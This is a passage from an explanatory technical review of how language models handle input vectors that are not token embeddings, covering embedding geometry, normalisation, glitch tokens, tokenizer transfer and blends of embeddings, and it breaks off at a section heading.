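# The off-manifold problem: how language models respond to input vectors that are not token embeddings

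## How vectors enter a language model, and when one counts as off-manifold

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Most tokens are common words or fragments of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. Because a network computes with numbers, the model first replaces each token in the text with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) whose length is fixed for each model: 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The embedding table is the matrix that holds all the embeddings, one row per token.

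Text typed into a model reaches it only as rows of this table. Researchers have also fed models other vectors, called continuous inputs: averages of several embeddings, vectors the model computed earlier, prompts found by numerical optimisation, features from an image encoder, and messages from a second model. The results range from fluent answers to gibberish. One explanation is that a text-only model is brittle to continuous inputs because its training never included any, and that training on images as well as text removes the problem. In *Vision Wormhole*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on the claim about image training when they pass messages between models through the image inputs of vision-language models.

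### From token to first layer

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), a paper on training models to reason with mixtures of embeddings, describes a language model as two functions applied in sequence. The first, E, takes a sequence of tokens and returns the matching rows of the embedding table. The second, T, is the stack of transformer layers, which takes those rows and returns a sequence of output vectors. A final step computes the next-token probabilities from these vectors.

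T receives vectors, not tokens. Its operations are matrix multiplications, sums and a few simple functions, which work on any list of 768 (or 4,096) numbers. No step checks whether the vector occurs in the table. So a person who has the model's weights can skip E and give T any vector with the right number of entries, but someone who can only send text to a company's server can't.

In GPT-2 and similar models, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a vector that encodes the token's position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, the smallest GPT-2 can therefore receive about 51 million different vectors at its first layer, which is still a finite number in a continuous space.

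### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

−[log p(x₂ | e(x₁)) + log p(x₃ | e(x₁), e(x₂)) + …]

where e(x) is the table row for token x. Every vector that appears in this expression is a row. Now imagine two networks that give identical outputs for every possible sequence of rows and wildly different outputs for the point halfway between the rows for "cat" and "dog". They have exactly the same loss on any text whatever, so nothing in the training objective favours one over the other. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, make the geometric version of this observation: a transformer's formulas cover the whole space, but inside a language model it acts only on the embedded tokens.

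The architecture and the weights both help determine the output at the halfway point. The network computes a continuous function, so a small enough step away from a row changes the output only a little, though continuity alone doesn't determine how small the step must be. Because matrix multiplication is linear, a matrix that maps "cat" and "dog" to similar results also maps their midpoint to a similar result. Training also adjusts the rows, so over a whole run the network receives many slightly different versions of each one. From the second layer on, the vector at a position depends on the preceding text, so the deeper layers have processed a much wider variety of vectors than the first layer has.

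A model won't necessarily fail on an input that its training never covered. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them, yet models regularly handle new sentences. *Soft Thinking* (2025) introduced a method for feeding probability-weighted mixtures of embeddings to unmodified models. *Soft Thinking* cautions in its appendix that these models have never encountered such mixtures, which are therefore outside their training distribution and can cause instability or "generation collapse". The same paragraph of the appendix reports that the mixtures improved the unmodified models' accuracy. Only experiments can show which of these effects a given kind of vector will have.

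### Length, direction and context

A vector has a length and a direction, and it sits somewhere in a sequence. Any of these can be unlike what training supplied.

Length is the easiest property to check. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the average length of the rows in three embedding tables: 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.09 in Llama 3.2-3B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B. A row multiplied by ten keeps its direction exactly, but becomes far longer than any row in the table. Norm matching, which rescales a vector to the typical length of a token embedding before it enters the model, fully corrects the length.

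Direction is harder, because two natural tests can give different results. The first measures how far the vector lies from the nearest row. The second checks whether it lies inside the convex hull of the rows, which *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines as the smallest convex set that contains all the points. For points in a plane, the hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band pulled tight around them. In any number of dimensions, it consists of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are positive or zero and sum to 1. A blend of token embeddings is therefore always inside the hull, but it can be far from every row. Conversely, a row at a corner of the hull, stretched by one percent, is outside the hull but almost indistinguishable from an ordinary input.

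This explains why two papers describe weighted sums of token embeddings differently. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) describes such a vector as remaining within the manifold of the model's original input space, which "helps alleviate" the out-of-distribution problem. *Soft Thinking* describes the same kind of vector as out-of-distribution. The first description is accurate if the test is whether the vector lies in the hull of the token embeddings, and the second is accurate if the test is whether the model received such vectors in training.

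How much does hull membership predict? Probably little. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones, and they doubt for that reason that the hull is a useful guide to how well a model generalises. Distance to the nearest row has its own oddity. *LLaCO* (2026), a method that generates text by removing noise from embeddings step by step, includes measurements of how much random noise it takes before a different token becomes the closest match in direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this measure of lost identity reached 10% only when the noise was nearly 11 times as long as the embedding. A vector like that stands about 85 degrees away from its original token, close to a right angle, and usually still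 has that token as its nearest neighbour. Its authors nonetheless warn that feeding such noisy vectors straight into the network causes a severe distribution shift, and they first convert each one into a blend of real embeddings. (Their published comparisons do not include a version without this conversion, so the severity is their judgement and not a measurement.)

A context fault occurs when the vector itself is familiar but its position or the surrounding sequence is unusual. Examples include the embedding row for "the" repeated two hundred times, and an ordinary text token placed in an image slot, a position that a vision-language model reserves for image vectors. This fault is a matter of degree, since nearly every prompt is a new sequence to some extent.

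### Why "manifold" is a loose word

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions around every point, like a curve or the surface of a ball. The rows of an embedding table are a finite set of isolated points, and infinitely many smooth surfaces pass through any such set, so "on the manifold" has no definite meaning until someone picks a surface. People usually mean that the rows look like samples from some smooth surface of modest dimension, and that a good input lies close to it.

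Robinson and colleagues tested whether token embeddings lie on a smooth manifold by counting how many other tokens fall within a given radius of a chosen token, and measuring how that count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. The slope of the count against the radius on logarithmic axes therefore gives the local dimension. For a smooth manifold, the slope should stay constant at radii small compared with the radius of curvature, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a more permissive structure, the fibre bundle, which allows the dimension to be lower at larger radii than at small ones, so only an increase in slope is evidence against it.

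They ran the test on four models with a significance threshold of 0.001. It rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's tokens, 33 of Llemma 7B's, 40 of Mistral 7B's and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's. There were fewer rejections of the fibre bundle hypothesis, with 19 in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

These numbers are small, roughly one token in a thousand. Chance would produce about as many at a threshold of 0.001 if the p-values were not corrected for the number of tests, though the paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing. The extreme cases are harder to attribute to chance, because each model's smallest p-value is still about 0.01 or less after a strict correction, which multiplies it by the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The variation in dimension is more striking than the rejections. A single manifold has the same dimension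 everywhere, but in GPT-2 the estimated short-range dimension is 20 or below for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or above for another quarter.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Their test assumes a bound on how sharply the surface bends, which they set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true surface bends more sharply, the test may reject a surface that is a manifold but very curved. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they leave that experiment to others, and they don't show that a model fails on vectors between the rows. Their work does show that distance from the manifold can't simply be looked up, so "off-manifold" is best taken to mean unlike the vectors that the model was trained to receive at that position.

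### What averaging does to length and direction

Averages are the simplest continuous inputs, and a short calculation shows how far they stray. Take k embeddings, each of length r, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The squared length of the average is the sum of all k² dot products, divided by k². Of these products, k pair a vector with itself and equal r², while the other k(k − 1) pair different vectors and equal cr². This gives

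length of the average = r × √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

When the embeddings are orthogonal (at right angles), c is 0 and the formula simplifies to r/√k. The midpoint of two embeddings then has length 0.71r, and the average of ten has length 0.32r.

The same square root is also the cosine of the angle between the average and each of its members, so a shorter average also points further away from them. Norm matching can rescale the average of ten orthogonal embeddings to length r, but the result is still 72 degrees away from each of them.

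Real embeddings are not orthogonal. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed the cosine between every pair of rows in 13 embedding tables and found that the average was above zero in every table, sometimes far above. Putting his averages into the formula gives the following.

| Embedding table | Mean cosine | Length of a midpoint | Length of an average of ten | Angle between that average and each member |
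|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly orthogonal | 0 | 0.71r | 0.32r | 72° |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.02 | 0.72r | 0.35r | 70° |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.27 | 0.80r | 0.59r | 54° |
| DistilBERT | 0.53 | 0.87r | 0.76r | 41° |

In GPT-2, the mean row length is 3.96, and a typical midpoint between two rows has length 3.15. It would be 2.80 if the rows were orthogonal. Averaging more rows gives a shorter vector, but never one much shorter than r√c, about 2.05 in GPT-2, because averaging preserves the component that all the rows share.

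Some tables have a smaller common component. In *LLaCO*'s noise tests, formulas that treat the rows as mutually orthogonal predicted the halfway point of the decay to within 2%, and the visible errors came from a few tokens with similar meanings. For such a table, r/√k is a good estimate for tokens picked at random.

In practice, though, a blend combines tokens to which the model assigns high probability at one position, rather than random tokens. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the embeddings of such candidates are relatively aligned, so their blend shrinks less than the table-wide average suggests. Unequal weights also reduce the shrinkage. A blend of two orthogonal embeddings of equal length, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, keeps 91% of that length and lies only 6 degrees from the heavier token.

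### What length does inside the first layer

Whether any of this matters depends on what the layers do with a vector's length. Two features of modern transformers decide that.

Each layer in a language model computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position, rather than replacing that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream for this reason, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. The sum starts from the input vector, so any vector a user inserts there remains part of the total through every layer.

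The other is normalisation. Before a sublayer computes its update, most recent models rescale the vector with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older method. For a vector x with D entries,

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/D + ε)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, g holds one learned multiplier per entry, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, the length cancels, so x and 10x give the same result. A sublayer that works on the normalised vector therefore computes the same update for both.

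Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm, because the normalisation comes before the sublayer F and touches only its input:

new vector = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The length of h does not affect the output of F, but it does affect the result when that output is added to h. If the update has length 1 and is perpendicular to h, the addition turns the vector by an angle whose tangent is 1/‖h‖. An input of length 1 turns by 45 degrees. An input of length 10 turns by only about 6 degrees, so the next layer receives nearly the raw input, although it was trained on heavily processed vectors. An input of length 0.1 turns by about 84 degrees, so the result points almost in the direction of the update. For an update of length C at an angle φ to the input, Li and colleagues give the tangent as C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ).

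Very short vectors have a further problem, because ε stops being negligible. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries per vector and an average row length of 0.80, so ‖x‖²/D is about 0.00018. A common setting for ε, one millionth, has almost no effect at that length. Shrinking the row tenfold lowers ‖x‖²/D to 0.0000018, and the normalised vector then comes out 20% too short.

Li and colleagues tested the angle calculation on vision-language models, where image vectors are often much longer than text embeddings (an average length of 40 against 1.08 in LLaVA-1.5). They compared each vector with itself one layer later. As the formula predicts, the long image vectors changed direction more slowly than the text vectors, and the difference was largest in the models with the largest gap in length. Ovis 2.5, which draws its image vectors from a learned visual vocabulary, was an exception. Its image vectors have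 length 64 against 1.38 for text, yet both kinds changed direction at almost the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrete vocabulary protects the model, but they did not test this.

The assumption of equal updates is also too simple. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports update sizes layer by layer, and in Qwen2-VL the text tokens get an enormous update at layer 1 that the image tokens do not get. If a model normally adds an update of length 10 to a text embedding of length 1, the embedding turns by 84 degrees. A midpoint of length 0.71 would turn by nearly the same amount, 86 degrees, but an input of length 10 would turn by only 45. In models of this kind, an overlong vector should therefore do more harm than a short one, and the modest shrinkage of a blend may not matter at all. Direction should still matter, because RMSNorm passes it through to every sublayer, changed only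 by fixed multipliers.

### What "brittle" can mean

People apply the word "brittle" to at least three different results, and each needs its own test.

The obvious one is gibberish: repeated fragments, broken syntax, text that never arrives at an answer. Reading the output is enough to detect it. A model can also produce a fluent and sensible answer that owes nothing to the inserted vector, because the rest of the prompt was sufficient. To catch this, an experimenter has to swap the vector for an unrelated one and see whether the answer changes. The remaining possibility is collapse onto a nearby token, where the model behaves as though it had received one ordinary embedding and loses whatever else the vector contained. Here the right test is to substitute that token's row and compare the outputs. (The "generation collapse" of *Soft Thinking* is a different thing, closer to gibberish.)

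Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a model uses a whole blend of tokens or only the most probable one. If the blend collapses onto its most probable token, the model behaves much as it would with normal text and may score just as well, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model understands blends.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) applies the substitution test to blends. Every 50 steps during generation, it runs the model twice from the same point, once with the blend and once with the embedding of the blend's most probable token, and compares the internal vectors and the predictions at each layer. The divergence between the predictions reached at most about 0.1, and the internal vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This result is consistent with collapse, but it would also occur if the blends already had nearly all their weight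 on one token. A mixture with 99% of its weight on one token lies about half a degree from that token's row when the two embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, and no network could be expected to treat it differently from the token itself. The spread of the weights, which the paper also reports, therefore matters as much as the similarity scores.

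## Embeddings for tokens the model never learned

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever occurred in its training text, so the model had little training on their embeddings, which often fail. Researchers have also computed embeddings for tokens that a model never had, and these often work without any change to the model's layers.

### How a row goes untrained

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a collection of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. This collection is normally smaller than the model's training data and may differ from it. If a string is common in the collection but missing from the training data, it gets a row in the embedding matrix that is barely trained.

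A single document can be enough to add a token to the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for computer code, to one page that used mock Latin to illustrate the longest possible variable name in Java. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces of each merge. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and also the fragment "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer rarely outputs because it nearly always merges it into the longer token.

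Models that share a vocabulary can differ in how many under-trained tokens they have, because the tokenizer's data may match one model's training data better than another's. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset used to build its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo v1.7 7B uses that tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 178. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in two models that reuse GPT-2's vocabulary, but it was not among the tokens confirmed as under-trained in GPT-2.

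### Finding these rows from the weights

Most recent models have a second table for output. To score each possible next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with that token's output row. Training updates an input row only when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the row drifts towards zero under weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks weights slightly, or stays at its random starting value if the developers don't apply weight decay to it. Output rows, however, change at every step, because the model has to learn a low score for every wrong token. The rows of tokens that are never the right answer all move in roughly the same direction.

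Land and Bartolo turned both effects into detectors. Where the tables are separate, they rank tokens by the length of the input row. Where one table does both jobs, they average the output rows of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and rank each row e by its cosine distance from u:

1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

In OLMo, whose training data is public, both measures correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred.

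To test the detectors, they prompted each model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. They confirmed 20 of 639 candidates in Llama 2 7B, 53 of 637 in Mistral 7B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

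### What models do when they receive one

People call these "glitch tokens" because of how models respond to them. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o responded to many of them by inventing a different string, which the models then couldn't tell apart from the original, or by repeating themselves. One token in the GPT-4o family appeared to make the model end its text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of glitch tokens in two newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

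The invented strings are weak evidence of brittleness. An embedding row that training never changed contains no information about its string, so no network could repeat that string, however stable its layers. Runaway repetition is better evidence, because a stable model could still have produced a sensible sentence. GlitchProber, a 2024 detection method, also revealed disturbances inside the model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that glitch tokens significantly shifted both the attention patterns and the values in the intermediate layers.

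Another weakness of the repetition test is that it needs a working output row as well as a working input row. In AI21's Jamba v0.1, the marker that opens each text has a clearly trained row, but the model never assigned the marker a probability above about 10⁻⁸, presumably because it is never the next token in training. Land and Bartolo acknowledge this asymmetry. Their counts are therefore good evidence of neglected tokens, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar input vectors.

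Later work has mostly improved detection and repair. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes one detector that looks for dense clusters in the embedding table and another that looks for tokens after which the model's predictions are most uncertain. Like Land and Bartolo, it attributes the problem to tokens occurring too rarely in training.

Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this broader definition, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary is glitch tokens, compared with the 0.4% that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, since a model can miscount the letters of a familiar word.

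Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the text and the model unchanged. When the string "fortawesome" entered one model as a single token, the model described a fort-building game. When the string was split into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described an icon library. Across ten models, this method fixed 85% of glitch tokens, so the layers could usually handle the string once it arrived as better-trained embeddings. Some of those repairs may have nothing to do with training, because shorter pieces make any word easier to spell. Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the text after a glitch token, which is identical in both versions. That text became 3.8% more predictable after the swap. This comparison isolates the effect of the glitch token as an input, and the average harm is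 small, though it covers the broad class of glitch tokens and not only the nearly untrained ones.

### Computing new rows with a hypernetwork

Tokenizer transfer means giving a trained model a different vocabulary, for instance one that splits German words into fewer pieces. Every token the model lacks then needs an input embedding and an output embedding. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) compute both with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network.

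Suppose the new vocabulary contains "improvement", which the old tokenizer splits into "im", "prove" and "ment". The hypernetwork takes the three old rows, passes them through a small transformer (three layers were enough), and returns one input row and one output row for the whole word. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a pool of texts, count all the substrings up to a maximum length, and add random noise to the counts.
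2. Make a vocabulary from the highest-scoring substrings and split a batch of the texts with it.
3. Compute rows for that vocabulary with the hypernetwork, and put them in place of the model's own.
4. Run the model on the batch, measure its next-token loss, and adjust the hypernetwork to lower it. The model's layers stay frozen.

Because the vocabulary changes at every step, the hypernetwork has to learn a general rule for combining pieces. Its first 10,000 steps, of 200,000, only teach it to reproduce the model's original rows. After that it minimises

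next-token loss + α × average distance between predicted and original rows

where the average covers the tokens that the sampled vocabulary shares with the original, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The new rows are therefore anything but arbitrary. The frozen model's own errors shape them, and the penalty holds the predictions for shared tokens close to rows the model already uses.

Minixhofer and colleagues used a hypernetwork to give Mistral 7B the vocabulary of GPT-2. The model's average over five English benchmarks fell from 76.9% to 73.0%, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 59.6% to 53.0%. FOCUS, an earlier method, copies the embeddings of shared tokens and makes each new embedding a weighted average of them, with weights based on similarity. With FOCUS, the model averaged 55.6% on the five benchmarks. The original model solved 29.3% of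 a set of Python problems. With a vocabulary designed for code, the hypernetwork version solved 18.9% and the FOCUS version solved none.

Accuracy fell more in other languages. On translations of MMLU, it dropped from 51.6% to 43.7% with a German vocabulary and from 49.9% to 35.1% with a Russian one. With FOCUS, accuracy was 26% in German and 27% in Russian, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

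Some of this loss comes from where the hypernetwork puts the rows rather than from a limit in the frozen layers. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained the hypernetwork to imitate the original model's behaviour instead of just predicting the next token. In one transfer, this raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5% to 74.0%.

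In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, which gave the most surprising result, Minixhofer and colleagues kept the original tokenizer but replaced the trained embedding rows with ones predicted by a hypernetwork. The model then needed 0.919 bits to encode each character of text, slightly fewer than the 0.930 it needed with its own rows, though the hypernetwork had probably trained on similar text, which would help. When they kept GPT-2's own rows but changed the rule for splitting text into tokens, it needed 1.005 bits. In this case, unfamiliar token sequences harmed the model's predictions more than unfamiliar vectors did.

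### Changing only the input

These transfers replace both the input and output tables, so a bad score might come from either. Feher, Vulić and Minixhofer (2024) separated the two effects in *Retrofitting Large Language Models with Dynamic Tokenization*. Their method merges adjacent tokens that often occur together in the current batch into longer tokens, up to whole words, and uses the same hypernetwork to compute an input row for each one. Mistral 7B then reads the shortened prompt with its layers unchanged. On MMLU, the model only has to compare the answers A, B, C and D, so it can score those letters with its original output rows.

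With its original output embeddings, Mistral stayed close to its normal accuracy on prompts that were 17% shorter on average. It consistently did worse with output embeddings generated by the hypernetwork. Feher and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance comes mainly from the output embeddings, not the input embeddings.

The quality of the input vectors still matters. As a baseline, Feher and colleagues used the plain average of a word's pieces, and in Mistral its accuracy fell quickly once the merging had gone about 30% of the way to whole words. In XLM-R, a model that analyses text but does not generate it, they measured how well the model picked out names of people and places. The score was 78.8 with the original tokens, 74.6 with hypernetwork rows for whole words, and 56.3 with averages. (Here they had first fitted a small adapter to the task, using the original tokens.)

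### Building rows from shared tokens

In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) build embeddings for new tokens without a hypernetwork. Their method requires a donor model that already has the new token, and a set of tokens that both models share. The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), first approximates the new token's embedding in the donor as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings for a few shared tokens. It picks the shared token whose embedding has the largest dot product, in absolute value, with the target, finds the best weight by least squares, and subtracts the weighted embedding from the target. It then repeats the search on the remainder, refitting all the weights each time, until it has k tokens. With k = 8, the Chinese word for "experts" becomes 0.166 × "experts" + 0.163 × "expert" + six smaller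 terms.

The same weights, applied to the other model's rows for the same tokens, give the new row:

new row = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₖeₖ

This works to the extent that the two embedding spaces are rotated copies of each other, because a rotation preserves weighted sums. Goddard and Fernandes Neto offer this as a justification but don't prove that it holds for every pair of models.

They moved Llama 3's vocabulary into Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The two vocabularies share about 54% of their tokens. The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Lower is better in the last column.

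| Rows for the new tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | WikiText, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original vocabulary) | 64.5 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 0.53 |
| OMP with k = 64 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 14.6 | 0.74 |
| Average of the whole table | 59.4 | 49.7 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Zeros | 58.5 | 49.5 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| FOCUS | 23.0 | 25.9 | 0.8 | 5.84 |

The zero-row control makes the OMP result look less impressive. On MMLU, zeros lowered the score by 6.0 points, and OMP recovered 3.7 of them. The rest of the score came from tokens that the two vocabularies share. In another transfer, from Qwen 2.5 to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, OMP kept MMLU at 36.4%, against an original 36.7%, and zeros did the same. That score can hardly have depended on the new rows, so it isn't evidence that they work.

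Zero vectors do little harm because, in a model without bias terms, RMSNorm leaves a zero vector at zero. At the first layer, that position therefore adds nothing to the others, and its own attention spreads evenly over the preceding text. Later layers can partly fill it in from context. FOCUS did far worse than zero vectors, so a misplaced vector can do more damage than a zero one. This result also confirms that the convex hull is a poor guide, because FOCUS makes new rows by averaging shared rows, which keeps them inside the hull, while OMP allows negative weights and can leave it.

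Arithmetic suffered most. Llama 3 has 1,110 number tokens of up to three digits, whereas Mistral NeMo splits numbers into single digits, and after the transfer the model often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. Goddard and Fernandes Neto also moved NeMo's vocabulary into Qwen 2.5 7B, which uses single digits too, and the GSM8K score fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. They take this as proof that OMP preserves mathematics when the number schemes match, but filling the missing rows with zeros scored 77.8%, and filling them with the table average scored 79.0%. The experiment supports their diagnosis that mismatched number schemes cause the collapse, but it doesn't show that OMP's rows helped.

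*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) later used the method to move a Portuguese vocabulary of 49,000 tokens into three Qwen3 models. Before any further training, the models kept much of their performance on the harder benchmarks but lost more on easy ones that depend on fluent language modelling.

### Whether this supports the off-manifold claim

Liu and colleagues cite Minixhofer and colleagues, Feher and colleagues and the 2025 follow-up as evidence for the off-manifold problem, including the claim that a vector mapped linearly from another model typically destabilises a text-only one. The cited papers do report failures. With FOCUS, Mistral did no better than guessing in German, and plain averages badly damaged XLM-R. These results show that a model can't make good use of some vectors, even some built from its own embedding rows.

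But the main finding of the same papers is that frozen models could handle the hypernetwork's vectors without having received them before, with a loss of a few points in English. Feher and colleagues attribute most of the loss in their experiments to the output side. These transfers would have failed, whatever the method, if novelty alone were enough to break a text-only model. OMP, which isn't among the three citations, is even closer to the disputed case because it carries vectors from one model to another through, in effect, an approximate linear map. The receiving model still works, with the large exception of arithmetic.

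These successes are limited to new embedding rows that each stand for a particular piece of text, as every input vector did in training, and that appear in prompts alongside many familiar tokens. The tokenizer papers didn't test messages distilled from another model's reasoning, which don't correspond to a particular piece of text.

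## Blends of token embeddings

A blend of several token embeddings does not stand for any particular piece of text, unlike the new rows in the tokenizer experiments. Some researchers have placed a single blend in an ordinary sentence. Others have let a model reason in blends for thousands of steps, with each output used as the next input.

### One blend in an ordinary sentence

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, took the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and moved from one to the other in small steps:

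blend = (1 − w) × e(apples) + w × e(bananas)

At each step they put the blend in place of the noun in a short prompt and recorded the next-token probabilities. They used six models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi 3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and left the weights unchanged.

The answers stayed sensible throughout the blend. As it moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to "Are ★ red?" (the star marks the blend) changed smoothly from yes to no. The model always answered yes when asked whether they are a fruit, and always continued "Alice bought some ★ at the" as if ★ were a noun. A blend of "cats" and "dogs" counted as an animal at every point, but whether it meowed depended on the weight given to each word. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat the word, the only likely answers were tokens related to the two blended words, so the blend had not simply become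 some third word.

When asked for the most common colour of a blend partway between red apples and yellow bananas, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green". Marro and colleagues conclude that these models treat the blend as a fruit in its own right, with a colour that neither end has.

In a broader test, the researchers chose 50 pairs of objects, wrote four yes-or-no questions for each pair, and moved between the two objects in 40 steps. They excluded about 41% of the cases because the two sentences had different numbers of tokens. For each question, they divided the steepest change in the answer by the answer's total range. If w runs from 0 to 1, a straight line scores 1 and a sudden jump scores about 40. The average was 6.2, with Llama 3 the most gradual at 5.0 and Phi 3 the steepest at 9.3. In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" also went at least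 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends, which the researchers say no simple account of interpolation can explain.

Marro and colleagues ran a related experiment with ordinary embeddings. In a transformer's attention step, each token normally counts once. They gave tokens a fractional "duration", which scales down their share of attention and moves the later positions closer. As they reduced the duration of four copies of the word "apple", Llama 3's count of the fruits fell from four to three, two and one. Across 200 such prompts, the six models produced 2.9 times as many different counts as they would have if duration had no effect. Only the context was unfamiliar in this experiment, and the models again responded in an orderly way.

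### How much of a blend survives

A model can give a sensible answer to a blend of token embeddings without reflecting most of what is in the blend. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) tested whether answers keep the blend's proportions. One blend was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and the prompt asked what colour it was. If the model kept the proportions, the answer would be 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. Averaged over six triples of this kind and ten wordings of the question, it was 99.5% red. Backour then tried 325 three-way blends in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. Almost all of them gave a nearly pure colour, and the borders between the regions for each colour were narrow.

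To find out where in the network this happens, Backour defines a recovered weight. Let h(w) be the hidden state at some layer when the input is a blend with weight w on one token and 1 − w on another. Then

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

In geometric terms, draw a line from h(0) to h(1) and drop h(w) onto it at a right angle. The recovered weight is how far along the line it lands. If the network preserves a 70/30 blend, α is 0.7. If the network treats the blend as the heavier token alone, α is 1. A score called CALIB summarises the errors over all weights:

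CALIB = 1 − (average of |α(w) − w|) / Z

The constant Z makes perfect preservation score 1 and a hard switch at w = 0.5 score 0. (When the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a hard switch has an average error of 1/4, so Z is 1/4.)

The test set has 1,000 pairs of words with contrasting properties. For example, "lava" and "fridge" are paired with the question of whether the thing is hot or cold. Backour kept a pair only if each word alone gave the right answer with a probability of at least 0.5. The same measurements on five copies of each network with random weights show how much distortion comes from the architecture alone.

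| Model | CALIB, trained | CALIB, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The loss builds up with depth, and most of it happens well after the unfamiliar vector has entered the network. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score is 0.82 after the first layer, 0.51 a quarter of the way through and 0.33 at the end. After the first layer, the trained Qwen model preserves blends better than its untrained copies, which score 0.70. Gemma 4 E4B reaches its lowest score, 0.39, a quarter of the way through and then partly recovers.

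### What training has to do with it

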